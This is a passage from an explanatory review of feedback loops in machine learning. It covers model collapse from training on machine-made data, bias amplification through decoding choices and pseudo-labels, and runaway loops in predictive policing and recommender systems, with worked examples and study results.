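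Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked again at the experiment behind that conclusion, in which the image generator StyleGAN2 produced small pictures of faces while the data accumulated. They argue that the error rises and then levels off, so the real images prevented collapse. The two teams also defined failure differently. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any growing distance from the real images as a failure, even if the distance had a limit.

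Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran their own test with about 200,000 photographs of celebrities and a simpler type of image generator, a variational autoencoder. When they replaced the earlier training data with generated images, the models eventually produced versions of a single face. When they added the generated images to the earlier data instead, the faces stayed varied, but glasses and accessories largely disappeared and the error kept rising slowly. The last model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them.

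In a third test, with models that generate the shapes of drug-like molecules, replacement did nearly all its damage in the first generation trained on generated data. So error doesn't always grow steadily, as it does in linear regression.

### What counts as collapse

In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) count eight definitions of model collapse in the research literature, some of which conflict. They argue that several of the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as developers discarding all their real data after every generation.

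Whether accumulation avoids model collapse can depend on how collapse is defined. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a model collapses if its error grows without limit, so in their regression example accumulation avoids collapse. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, instead compare a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. By generation 10 the accumulated pool is ten times its original size. That much natural data would have cut the error to about a tenth of its starting value, while accumulation leaves it at 1.55 times that value. The error is then about 15 times what it would have been with natural data, and the gap widens with every generation.

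Both descriptions are correct. The first relates to the fear that future models will become useless, and the evidence on accumulation considerably weakens that fear. The second is about whether models will keep improving. A developer who expects more data to bring better models will be disappointed if the extra data came from earlier models.

A developer who has kept the original data can recover from collapse by training a new model on it. Some researchers nevertheless call collapse irreversible, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) states that recovery is nearly impossible once a model has collapsed. That is true inside a closed loop, where no outside data can restore a lost phrase.

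### Can a tiny machine-made share do harm?

The most worrying result for practical training is that as little as 0.1% machine-made data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Dohmatob and colleagues proved this, according to *Context Collapse* (2026), and call it strong model collapse.

A simple average shows how that can happen. Suppose a developer estimates an average from n examples, and a share p of them comes from a model whose answers are off by b. If the examples have a variance of 1:

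expected squared error ≈ 1/n + (p × b)²

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. With p = 0.1% and b = 1, the second term is one millionth. At 10,000 examples, it adds only 1% to the error, too little to notice. At a million examples, the two terms are equal. At 100 million, contamination accounts for 99% of the error, and more data of the same kind would barely reduce it.

Dohmatob's result is therefore compatible with the optimistic ones. A tiny share of machine-made data can stop a model from improving without making it worse, and the error at which improvement stops may be very low. That error also depends on how wrong the machine-made data are (b). If better models produce better text, b shrinks from one generation to the next, and the error floor drops too.

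In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues trained language models on different mixtures of human-written and machine-made text and found that performance fell as the machine-made share rose. They tested only one round of training on machine-made text, so their results can't show what would happen over many generations.

### When accumulation is enough

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) examine whether the regression result extends to models fitted by maximum likelihood when machine-made data are gradually added to the original set. Under standard statistical conditions, error stays under control even as the human share of the data shrinks towards zero. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Synthetic Data* that the main result requires the amount of data per generation to grow with the number of generations.

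Barzilai and Shamir also constructed models that break the conditions, some of which collapse arbitrarily quickly even though all the original data remain in the training set. These are mathematical constructions, though, and don't show that ordinary language models behave this way.

In practice, new human data usually keeps arriving as well. Amin and colleagues, all at Google, worked out how much it helps when a developer accumulates everything and can't tell the two kinds of data apart. They estimate an average over many rounds, with a fixed machine-made share in every new batch. This is how much the squared error eventually falls when the number of rounds increases tenfold:

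| Machine-made share of each new batch | Fall in error from ten times as many rounds |
|---|---|
| Well below one half | to about a tenth |
| Three quarters | to about a third |
| Nine tenths | to about two thirds |
| All | no fall |

When less than half of the training data is machine-made, that data makes the error larger, but the model learns at the usual rate. Above half, it learns more slowly. It still approaches the truth as long as some human data arrives, but at nine tenths, progress is so slow that it may make no practical difference.

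When a model sorts things into categories, one half is also a turning point for the share of training labels that come from the old model. Suppose the old model mislabels a certain kind of case and supplies 60% of the new labels. Most of the labels for this case will then be wrong, and a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with the labels will keep the mistake, however much data it collects. Amin and colleagues proved that error can stop falling in this way even when the model only has to find the cut-off between two categories on a line. The same majority effect explains how a medical term can disappear from a translation system's output.

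Amin and colleagues also proved that other learning methods reach the right answer with any share of machine-made data below 100%. These methods don't account for limits on computing time, so nobody could simply apply them to a large language model. But they show that contamination doesn't make the stall unavoidable, because the stall comes from treating all the data alike.

### How much fresh human data is needed

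Three other results from 2026 concern developers who mix fresh data into each generation. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied diffusion models, which make images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. If a fraction α of each training set is fresh, then an error made m generations ago counts towards the present total with a weight of:

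(1 − α)²ᵐ

The formula applies when each generation adds only a small error. It multiplies the old error by the square of the machine-made share of the data, which plays the role of the loop gain from the first part of this account. If half the data is fresh, a quarter of an old error remains after one generation. If a tenth is fresh, 12% remains after ten generations, and a constant error added each generation builds up to about five times its size. In a simulation, the generated points spread out and lost their original clusters over 20 generations when a tenth of the data was fresh, but stayed in place when nine tenths was. Collapse can therefore make output more scattered as well as more uniform.

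*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) derives a ratio of human to machine-made data that guarantees stability, and concludes that models need more human data than earlier work implied. The ratio depends on the probability of the rarest outcome that the model has to preserve. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 and the model samples at normal temperature, the formula requires more than two million human examples for every machine-made one.

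No developer could meet that condition, and it is probably far stricter than necessary. Marchi and colleagues proved that enough human data ensures stability, but they did not prove that a smaller amount leads to collapse. In the same equations, any constant supply of human data is enough when there is no training error and the temperature is normal, as in Hardt's analysis. *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu et al., 2025) likewise found that a constant proportion of real data is enough for convergence in the systems it studied. The two-million figure seems to reflect how hard it is to prove a guarantee for very rare outcomes.

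Most of this work studies a single model, but text on the web comes from many. Wu and colleagues represent the models as a network, with an arrow from each model to those trained on its output. They call a model safe if everything it learns from can be traced back to a stable source, such as human data or a model that no longer changes. If even one of its sources can't be, the model collapses.

Suppose company A retrains a chatbot only on the chatbot's own output, while company B trains on human text and on A's output. A's errors grow without limit, and B takes in a fixed share of them each time it trains, so B's model collapses too. The theorem behind this example assumes that B never filters A's text or stops using it. A real company would probably do one or the other long before A's output became useless. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* confirms that an outside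 check on generated data can prevent collapse.

### Losses that averages hide

Even a stable loop can settle on output that differs from the original data. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, found a cause that would remain even if the model learned perfectly. Developers usually stop a diffusion model's noise removal slightly before the end, because the last steps are numerically unstable. This leaves a slight blur on each image, and the next model trains on the blurred images and adds more blur.

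With a constant share α of fresh data, the process settles on a mixture of images blurred once, twice, three times and so on. The average number of blurs is 1/α, so it is 2 when half the data is fresh and 10 when a tenth is. Broad structure survives well, while fine detail and small separate clusters fade. In principle, stopping a little later in each generation, so that the leftover blur shrinks towards zero, eventually removes the build-up.

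A developer who only counts the outputs in each category can miss losses within a category. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained an image generator on small pictures of clothing and accessories, in which bags were the rarer group. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Some other items had changed enough that the classifier labelled them as bags, which made up for the missing ones in the count.

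The experiment used only 128 images per generation and deliberately disturbed some of the generated ones, so the 57% isn't a forecast for commercial systems. But the measurement problem is likely to be general. A language model might mention a small country as often as before while giving vaguer or wrong details about it.

The stable result can also be more orderly than the original data. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes simple networks that learn from one another's outputs over many generations and can settle on a structured, language-like dataset. This is useful if the aim is a regular system of rules, but less so if irregular cases in the original data were correct.

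### Has the web made models worse?

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI text in August 2026. If that share kept rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, it would pass one half around the end of 2029. The share among newly written pages is probably higher already, because much of the web is older than chatbots.

The share of pages gives a rough upper estimate of the machine-generated share of a training set. If 24% of the training text came from earlier models and every error in it survived, the loop gain would be 0.24, and error would level off at about 1.3 times the error each training run adds.

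Sources that developers regard as human can also contain machine-generated data. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that such data has entered test collections and the work of paid human annotators. A company that buys human-written examples to balance a contaminated web crawl may therefore receive some chatbot output.

Language models have so far shown little sign of the decline that the closed-loop experiments produced. Newer models have generally been much better than older ones, even though the amount of machine-made text on the web has grown with each generation. Developers also use such text on purpose. *It's All Training* (2026), for example, presents a recipe for training a language model entirely on synthetic data. This is strong evidence against a rapid collapse of models in general.

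It is weaker evidence that contamination does no harm. Developers have also increased computing power, improved their training methods and filtered their data more carefully, and any of these could hide a moderate loss. Closed-loop experiments can't settle this because they leave out most of what developers do. As with Google Translate, a direct test would compare models trained with and without the machine-made pages. Researchers would have to test rare facts, small languages and variety of expression separately, since an average score could hide losses in all three.

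ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the web has been through only a few generations of chatbots. In Gerstgrasser's small models, four generations caused clear damage under full replacement but none under accumulation, and with a fixed budget the decline was gradual. The web is closer to the last two cases, so a few years without clear damage don't rule out a slow loss.

Old web crawls give developers some protection, because text collected before 2022 contains almost no chatbot output. It preserves grammar, history and most of what people had written about the world by then, but it doesn't cover anything that happened later. For new events, slang and science, developers depend on recent text, where the machine-made share is highest.

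## Why a model's commonest answers become commoner still

When models learn from earlier models' output, chance gradually removes rare answers. Many systems also always give the answer they rate most likely, which increases the majority answer's share of each new training set much faster than chance does. A model that samples answers in proportion to their probability avoids this second effect, but it gets more individual answers wrong, and it can still be wrong about particular groups even when its overall mix of answers is right.

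### The likeliest answer or a random draw

Turkish has one pronoun, *o*, for both "he" and "she". Suppose human translators write "he" 70% of the time when a sentence gives no clue, and a translation model learns that figure exactly. The model can always output "he", the likeliest answer. Or it can sample, which means drawing "he" with a probability of 70% and "she" with a probability of 30%. The next training set then contains this share of "he":

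share of "he" = human share of the data × 70% + machine-made share × share of "he" in the model's output

| Machine-made share of the next training set | "He", if the model gives the likeliest answer | "He", if the model samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| One half | 85% | 70% |
| Nine tenths | 97% | 70% |

The model has learned the probabilities correctly. The distortion comes entirely from how it uses them, so even unlimited data wouldn't change the middle column.

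Many systems fall between the two methods. They use a low temperature, which exaggerates the model's preferences and can raise the loop gain above 1. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the model squares the odds, so 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9, and it writes "he" 84% of the time. If half of each new training set is machine-made, that figure rises to 92% in the second generation and settles at about 96%. If all of it is machine-made, the third generation writes "he" 99.9% of the time.

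### Consistent calibration

In Taori and Hashimoto's general model of this process, each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. The developer then trains a new model from scratch on all the examples, old and new. The inputs, such as photos, always come from the same source, so only the labels can drift.

Given a measure of bias, such as the share of "he", a training method is consistently calibrated if, on average, the measure in the model's outputs stays within a fixed distance δ of its value in the training data. This must hold for every possible labelling of the inputs, because the labels change from round to round. The version of the paper published in 2023 calls this condition "uniform faithfulness".

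The limit on bias follows from the worst case, in which every model adds δ to the bias of its data. Only the machine-made part of the data carries the old bias forward, so the bias settles where:

bias = δ + k/(m + k) × bias

If we assume that δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, solving this gives (m + k)/m × δ, the limit from the first part of this account.

A sampler that has learned the probabilities exactly has a δ of zero, so it adds no bias in any round. The model that always writes "he" is 30 points off from the start. If half the new data is machine-made, the theorem's upper limit on its bias is 60 points, which would put "he" at 130%. Since a share can't exceed 100%, the theorem doesn't rule out the majority answer becoming the only answer.

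Some classifiers behave like samplers even though they always output their top answer. Taori and Hashimoto base this on a conjecture by Nakkiran and Bansal about networks that fit their training labels perfectly. Suppose two thirds of a set of indistinguishable photos have the label "nurse" and the rest "doctor". A network that has memorised all of them may give each new photo the label of the old photo it most resembles. About two thirds of the new labels will then be "nurse", as if each had been drawn at random from the old labels.

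### Dogs, cooks and quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto first tested the theory on an image classifier, using artificial pictures, half of which showed dogs. They trained it on 50,000 pictures and added 5,000 more in each of 90 rounds. The share of pictures the classifier labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Its accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because it had far more data. Networks of this kind identify about 94% of such pictures correctly, so there were few doubtful cases in which the classifier could favour the most common label.

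The other two experiments were less conclusive. In one, a model labeled photos of people with both the activity and the person's sex. The team measured bias on activities for which 60 to 80% of the human labels were female. In the other, GPT-2 completed sentences using two methods. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the most likely candidates, which together account for 90% of the probability. Beam search looks for the continuation that is most likely as a whole. The team counted quotation marks because repetitive completions tended to contain many of them.

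These are the results when 80% of the new data was machine-made:

| Measure | Human data | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled female, 16 rounds | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Quotation marks per completion, sampling, 13 rounds | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per completion, beam search, 13 rounds | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Toxic completions, sampling, 13 rounds | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
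| Toxic completions, beam search, 13 rounds | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |

Most of the gender bias appeared in the first model, before there was any feedback. The feedback loop then reduced the share of people labelled male from 10% to 3%. Using human labels for half the new data barely helped, and the last model still labelled 95% of the people female.

The number of quotation marks in beam search's output more than doubled, a larger rise than the theorem allows for a calibrated method. Sampling was much more stable. Amplification can also go in a direction a developer likes. Beam search's output started out less toxic than the human text and became even less toxic.

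Memorising can make a classifier act like a sampler, so the team tried it as a remedy with beam search too. They trained GPT-2 five times as long, until it had largely memorised its training text. The last model then produced 0.8 quotation marks per completion instead of 5.7.

The method made the model much worse. Perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599. In the published version, Taori and Hashimoto report that a measure of coherence fell from 0.35 to 0.26. A quarter of the model's five-token sequences were copied from the training data, compared with 11% before. The experiment supports the theory, but the method is a poor choice for a product, because with ordinary sampling the model produced even fewer quotation marks and copied only 2% of its sequences.

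### Confident guesses as labels

The same reinforcement occurs within a single training run when a model labels its own examples. Developers often have a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, so they have the model predict the missing labels and also train it on those predictions, called pseudo-labels. If the model rates a photo of a dog as 60% likely to be a cat, training on the label "cat" raises that probability, so the next round starts with a larger error.

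Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call this confirmation bias. They found that a network's certainty about the images it misclassified rose sharply during training. Their basic method recorded the network's full probabilities, which should have preserved its uncertainty, but it also included a term that pushed each pseudo-label towards a single category.

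They tested two remedies on small pictures in ten categories. The first blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, so that the network learns to be less certain. The second guarantees at least 16 images with real labels in every batch of 100. Without that rule, a network with 500 real labels sees about one per batch. The table gives the share of new images that the network labelled wrongly:

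| Training method | 500 real labels | 4,000 real labels |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels only | 43.6% | 19.3% |
| Basic pseudo-labels | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With at least 16 real labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With blended images | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

The first row comes from a different set of test images, so it is only roughly comparable with the others, but the contrast is large. The network's own guesses helped a great deal when there were 4,000 real labels, but with 500 the basic method probably did worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias gets worse as real labels become scarcer.

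The real labels in each batch act like the human data in Taori and Hashimoto's model. The network still makes mistakes, but some of them keep conflicting with the real labels. How well the two remedies work also depends on the network's design. A different design with 500 labels still got 29.5% of images wrong with both remedies, and it needed further measures against overfitting to bring that down to 10.9%. Under the right conditions, training a model on its own guesses is a standard way to improve it.

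### Fairness under repeated training

The growth of a majority can harm groups of people as well as displace words. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of classifiers, each on labels from the one before. In two digit-recognition tasks, they coloured the digits to create a larger and a smaller group. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15% over 40 generations. On the harder task, the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions grew by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

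A developer could easily have missed this decline, because each classifier looked almost 100% accurate and perfectly fair when Wyllie and colleagues scored it against its predecessor's labels. The decline showed up only when they scored the classifiers against the original labels. Replacing half the training data with real examples slowed the decline considerably.

They also tried choosing each training batch so that every combination of group and label appeared about equally often. This goes further than calibration, which preserves any imbalance in the original data. If 70% "he" is unfair, even a perfect sampler will reproduce that unfairness indefinitely. The balanced batches narrowed the gap between groups in favourable predictions on the digits, but didn't make a face classifier fairer, because the image generator supplying its training images produced too few usable faces from most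 racial groups.

In language models, bias can grow even when the model samples its text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on biographies it had partly written. Each biography began with the first 30 tokens of one written by a human, and the model wrote the rest at a temperature of 0.9, which is close to plain sampling. The researchers then asked the model to pick each person's profession from two similar ones, such as nurse and physician. They combined the differences in its success with men and women into one score, where higher means more biased.

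| | Before | After 1 round | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap score | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 |
| Perplexity on the current training text | 16.1 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| General knowledge test | 42.1% | 42.0% | 32.1% |

The model became better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and male professors than female ones, so existing associations grew stronger. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before ordinary measures of quality do. Results from the first round support this, since the gap widened while the knowledge score barely moved. The falling perplexity is much weaker evidence, because they measured it on the text used in each round. That text was increasingly the model's own, so perplexity may have fallen only because the text became easier to predict.

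The pattern also depended on how the model wrote the biographies. When it wrote whole biographies from three human examples, the gap rose to 18.8 after two rounds but returned to 13.5 after five. By then, the model scored 24.6% on the knowledge test, about the same as guessing, so the smaller gap was hardly an improvement. These results come from one small model and one collection of biographies, and larger models may behave differently.

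### The price of sampling

Sampling keeps the proportions right by giving up some accuracy on each answer. If the right pronoun is "he" 70% of the time and nothing in the sentence helps, a model that always writes "he" is right 70% of the time. For a sampler, the chance of being right is:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

Here p is the probability of the more likely answer. With two possible answers, the loss is at most 12.5 percentage points, and it shrinks to zero as the model becomes certain. Still, a patient who wants a diagnosis has good reason to prefer the most likely one to one drawn at random.

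A developer who stores a system's answers can show users the most likely answer and still save the full probabilities for training. This doesn't work for text scraped from the web, where only the published answer is available.

People can also skew the balance when they choose which outputs to publish. Taori and Hashimoto assume that every model output returns to the data, but concede that users post the outputs they like. Suppose a model writes "he" 70% of the time, and users publish 90% of the translations with "he" but only 60% of those with "she". "He" then makes up about 78% of the published translations, although the model's own outputs were perfectly calibrated.

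### An average that looks right

A model can match the overall proportions and still get the proportions wrong in every group. Suppose half of the sentences are about engineers and half are about nurses, and human translators write "he" for 90% of the engineers and 50% of the nurses, which averages 70%. A model that writes "he" for every engineer and 40% of the nurses also averages 70%, so checking only the overall rate would miss both errors.

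Taori and Hashimoto's photo experiment produced this pattern with real data. The model labelled even more people female in activities where women were the majority. In activities where women made up 20 to 40% of the people, the share it labelled female fell below 10% after 16 rounds. The two changes would largely have cancelled out in an average across activities.

The theorem's guarantee about the overall share of "he" therefore does not extend to sentences about nurses. Developers can check each group separately, but there are far more possible groups than anyone can test, and small groups give noisy results. In a sample of 100 sentences, a true share of 70% will often come out five points too high or too low.

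### When relevant variables drop out

Even random noise that mimics real variation can't restore a connection the model has failed to learn. Zhang and Chen's *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) studies predictions made from thousands of measurements, such as gene activity. Researchers often screen these variables first, keeping those most strongly associated with the outcome and discarding the rest. If an earlier model supplied the outcomes, the variables are ranked by their association with that model's predictions instead of with real outcomes.

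In the simplest case, the variables are unrelated to one another, and each model learns from r examples of p variables, with fewer examples than variables. Each model then captures only part of the pattern and passes that part on. If each generation discards the earlier data, the average strength of the original signal after g generations is:

(r/p)ᵍ

With 50 examples and 100 variables, the signal halves each generation and is down to about a thousandth after ten. Eventually the screening is no better than a random choice. At that point, if three of 4,000 variables matter and the screening keeps 100, the chance that it keeps all three is about 1 in 66,000. Adding realistic noise to the labels, as a sampler would, doesn't restore the signal.

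This loss is harder to repair than a wrong label, because a final model trained on perfect data still can't use a variable that the screening has removed. Zhang and Chen confirmed the effect on a dataset with 71 observations of 4,088 genes. As the labels passed through more generations, the genes selected by three screening methods overlapped less and less with those selected from real labels. Models fitted to the selected genes made larger errors, even when the final fit used real labels.

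Using real labels for half the examples helped, and so did keeping all the earlier data, which protected the selection best for two of the three screening methods but was less reliable for the third. Neither remedy is guaranteed to work. When variables are correlated, an irrelevant one can rank above a relevant one in the combined data, and collecting more of the same data only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

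## When the model decides which data are collected

A training set can mislead even when every record in it is correct. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Police record the crimes they find where they patrol, and a film site records clicks only on the films it showed. In each example, an earlier decision, often a model's, determines which cases get a label. Researchers call the resulting labels selective labels.

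When a model decides which data are collected, it may never collect the data that would correct some of its mistakes. Suppose a bank's model wrongly rates restaurant owners as safe and taxi drivers as risky. The restaurant owners get loans, some default, and the next model is trained on those defaults. The taxi drivers get no loans, so the bank has no record that they would have repaid. The loop gain is below 1 for the first mistake and exactly 1 for the second. Testing the model on past loans won't reveal the second mistake, because those loans include no taxi drivers.

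### Two districts and an urn

The best-known analysis of such a loop concerns predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) models this loop with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for crimes police have discovered in district A, and black balls for crimes discovered in district B.

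1. Each day, the police draw a ball at random and put it back. Its colour decides which district they patrol.
2. If the patrol finds a crime, they add a ball of that district's colour. If it finds nothing, they add nothing.
3. The next day they draw from the updated urn.

Nobody records anything in the district without a patrol. The chance that A gains a ball on a given day is therefore:

A's share of the balls × chance that a patrol in A finds a crime

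The district's crime rate counts twice over time. More crime means more discoveries per patrol, and more discoveries bring more patrols.

Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 11% of days in area A and on 10% of days in area B. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 52% of their days in A. Ensign and colleagues proved that A instead ends up with all the patrols.

How long that takes depends on what happens to old records. The urn keeps every ball, which makes it very slow. On average, and leaving chance aside, A's lead over B doubles only when B's count has grown about a thousandfold. Starting from ten balls each, one patrol a day would need nearly 800 years to reach a ratio of two to one. But many systems give recent crimes more weight. If each round of patrols follows only the discoveries of the round before, the ratio between the districts is multiplied by 1.1 every time:

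| Rounds | A's share of patrols, if patrols find crime on 11% and 10% of days | The same, at 15% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 60% |
| 10 | 72% | 98% |
| 25 | 92% | over 99% |
| 50 | 99% | over 99% |

A department that sends every patrol to the district with more records reaches the same result in a single round. Its policy is like always choosing the most likely pronoun in a translation instead of sampling one.

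When the two crime rates are equal, the patrols have no tendency to move towards either district or back to an even split. The share settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. With ten of each, about two runs in three end with A getting between 39% and 61% of the patrols. A large starting record makes the final split less variable, but it also preserves any imbalance it contains. If police have always patrolled A more and so start with 600 balls for A and 400 for the other district, A will receive about 60% of patrols indefinitely, even though the districts have the same amount of crime.

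Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with figures from Oakland, California. One district started with 609 balls, another with 379 and a third with 7. If only the first two are compared, the first district's correct share was 56.7%. It started with 61.6%, and the loop pushes that share up, further from the correct one.

### Crimes that residents report

Police also learn about crimes from victims, who call whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues found that adding such reports weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. In a small calculation, again with rates of 11% and 10%, A's share settles at 54%, close to the correct 52%, if residents report as many crimes as a permanent patrol would discover. If they report only a tenth as many, it settles at 63%.

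The loop should therefore be weak for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report, and strong for drug possession, which the police mostly find by looking for it. But reports can also be biased if people in some neighbourhoods trust the police less and call less often.

### Repairing the estimate by discarding discoveries

Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to discoveries from heavily patrolled districts. After finding a crime, the police draw a second ball from the urn, and they add a ball for the crime only if the second ball has the other district's colour. If A holds 90% of the balls, they add a ball for one in ten of A's discoveries and nine in ten of B's.

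Let p be A's share of the balls, and let a and b be the chances of finding a crime in A and B. The expected additions per day are:

district A: p × a × (1 − p)

district B: (1 − p) × b × p

Both contain p × (1 − p), so the ratio of the additions is a to b, whatever the current shares. The urn then settles at the true proportions, even if it starts out badly skewed.

At a split of 90 to 10, the repair would require the police to ignore 82% of their discoveries when updating the system. It also assumes that an hour of patrol is equally thorough in both districts. If officers search more people in A, they will find more crime there per visit, and this will raise A's estimated crime rate in the corrected urn. According to *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024), repairs of this sort suit systems trained on arrests, but not all patrol software is trained on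 arrests.

The urn model also leaves out deterrence. It assumes fixed crime rates, but real patrols may prevent some crime. That would be balancing feedback, which could slow the runaway or stop it short of 100%.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested PredPol's algorithm on Oakland's crime records. PredPol, a large vendor of policing software, had published the method behind its product. The algorithm gives each square on a map a baseline crime rate and raises that rate after every recorded crime, by an amount that fades with time. The squares with the highest predicted rates get extra patrols the next day.

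No complete record of crime exists to compare with police data, so Lum and Isaac chose drug offences, for which a national health survey gave an independent estimate. They combined the survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Drug arrests, however, were concentrated in two mostly poor and non-white areas, which had about 200 times as many as areas elsewhere in the city. The algorithm, when run on the police records, would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, though estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

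That result shows a model copying a bias, without any feedback. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which police found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the extra crimes went into the next day's data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted squares grew wider than it did with the original records. That widening follows almost directly from assuming that police find more crime where they are sent, and the 20% was a guess, so the simulation gives little idea of how fast a real system would drift.

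A more recent simulation, set in Baltimore, has the same pattern. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), patrols were spread less evenly after about a year than on the first day.

Critics raised several objections to the Oakland study, and Lum answered them in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*:

- *PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests.* The Oakland data also included reports that led to no arrest. Lum adds that reports can be as uneven as arrests, since people in some places call the police more.
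- *People don't only use drugs at home*, so a map of where users live is a poor guide to where drug crime happens. Lum replies that most use takes place indoors, in homes or at social events, and that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession. This defence is only partial, because a nightclub isn't a home. But the second simulation doesn't depend on the map.
- *PredPol doesn't predict drug crime.* Lum and Isaac picked it because an independent measure existed, and they meant the argument to apply to any model trained on uncorrected police records.

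The last objection is the strongest one to treating the study as a description of PredPol. The Markup (2021) also points out that the study used none of the company's predictions. But the company's reason for avoiding drug crime supports the general argument. Its spokesman told Mic that officers can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods, and the loop should be strong when officers can do this.

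### A field trial in Los Angeles

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler looked for bias in a real deployment. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days, and a police analyst chose them on the others. The officers didn't know which had chosen them. The algorithm learned from reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars.

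The racial make-up of the people arrested didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests per division were about the same or slightly lower with the algorithm, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better predictions, since the algorithm's boxes also contained more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% with the algorithm and 14.9% without it.

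This is good evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests more biased than analysts' maps did over those months. It does little to show whether the analysts' maps were fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't reveal a slow feedback loop, because the two kinds of day alternated within the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the crime records could have affected both the algorithm and the analyst.

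The doubling inside the boxes would have mattered if the software had learned from arrests, because its boxes would then have supplied twice as many new records each day as the analysts' boxes did. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that pessimism may be warranted if such software is extended to arrests or to offences that police pursue at their own discretion.

### Recommenders that learn from their own suggestions

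A recommender's records have the same gap. A film that the site never showed has no clicks, and the records used to train the next model don't show whether users disliked it or never saw it.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users over 1,000 time steps, with ten new items at each step. Every user had fixed tastes and picked one item per step, based on how appealing it looked and how high it was listed. They compared four common methods, such as recommending popular items or items that similar users chose, with random recommendations and with ideal recommendations based on each user's true tastes.

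To measure how alike two users had become, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two people have each watched ten films and have five in common, the result is 5/15, or a third. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should like similar things. They therefore tested whether the overlap exceeded what the ideal recommender produced.

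When the team trained each system only once, overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When they repeatedly retrained the systems on users' choices, overlap rose above that level for all four methods and kept rising, with no matching gain in how much users liked what they chose. Users whose tastes the systems served worst tended to be pushed closest to their nearest neighbours. Tastes never changed in this simulation, so the narrowing came entirely from what the systems showed people.

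Chaney and colleagues also warn that new recommenders are usually tested on how well they predict clicks people made under an old one. Those clicks partly reflect what the old system recommended, so the test favours new systems that resemble it. Their example is MovieLens, a film site whose public data researchers use heavily. The site recommends films by comparing users, so methods that do the same will probably look better on its data than they deserve.

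*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose tastes also change. At each step, the user saw five of 100 items. Clicking a typical item slightly raised the user's interest in it, and ignoring it lowered that interest by the same amount. In runs of 5,000 steps, every recommender except the random one soon narrowed both its suggestions and the user's strongest interests to about five items.

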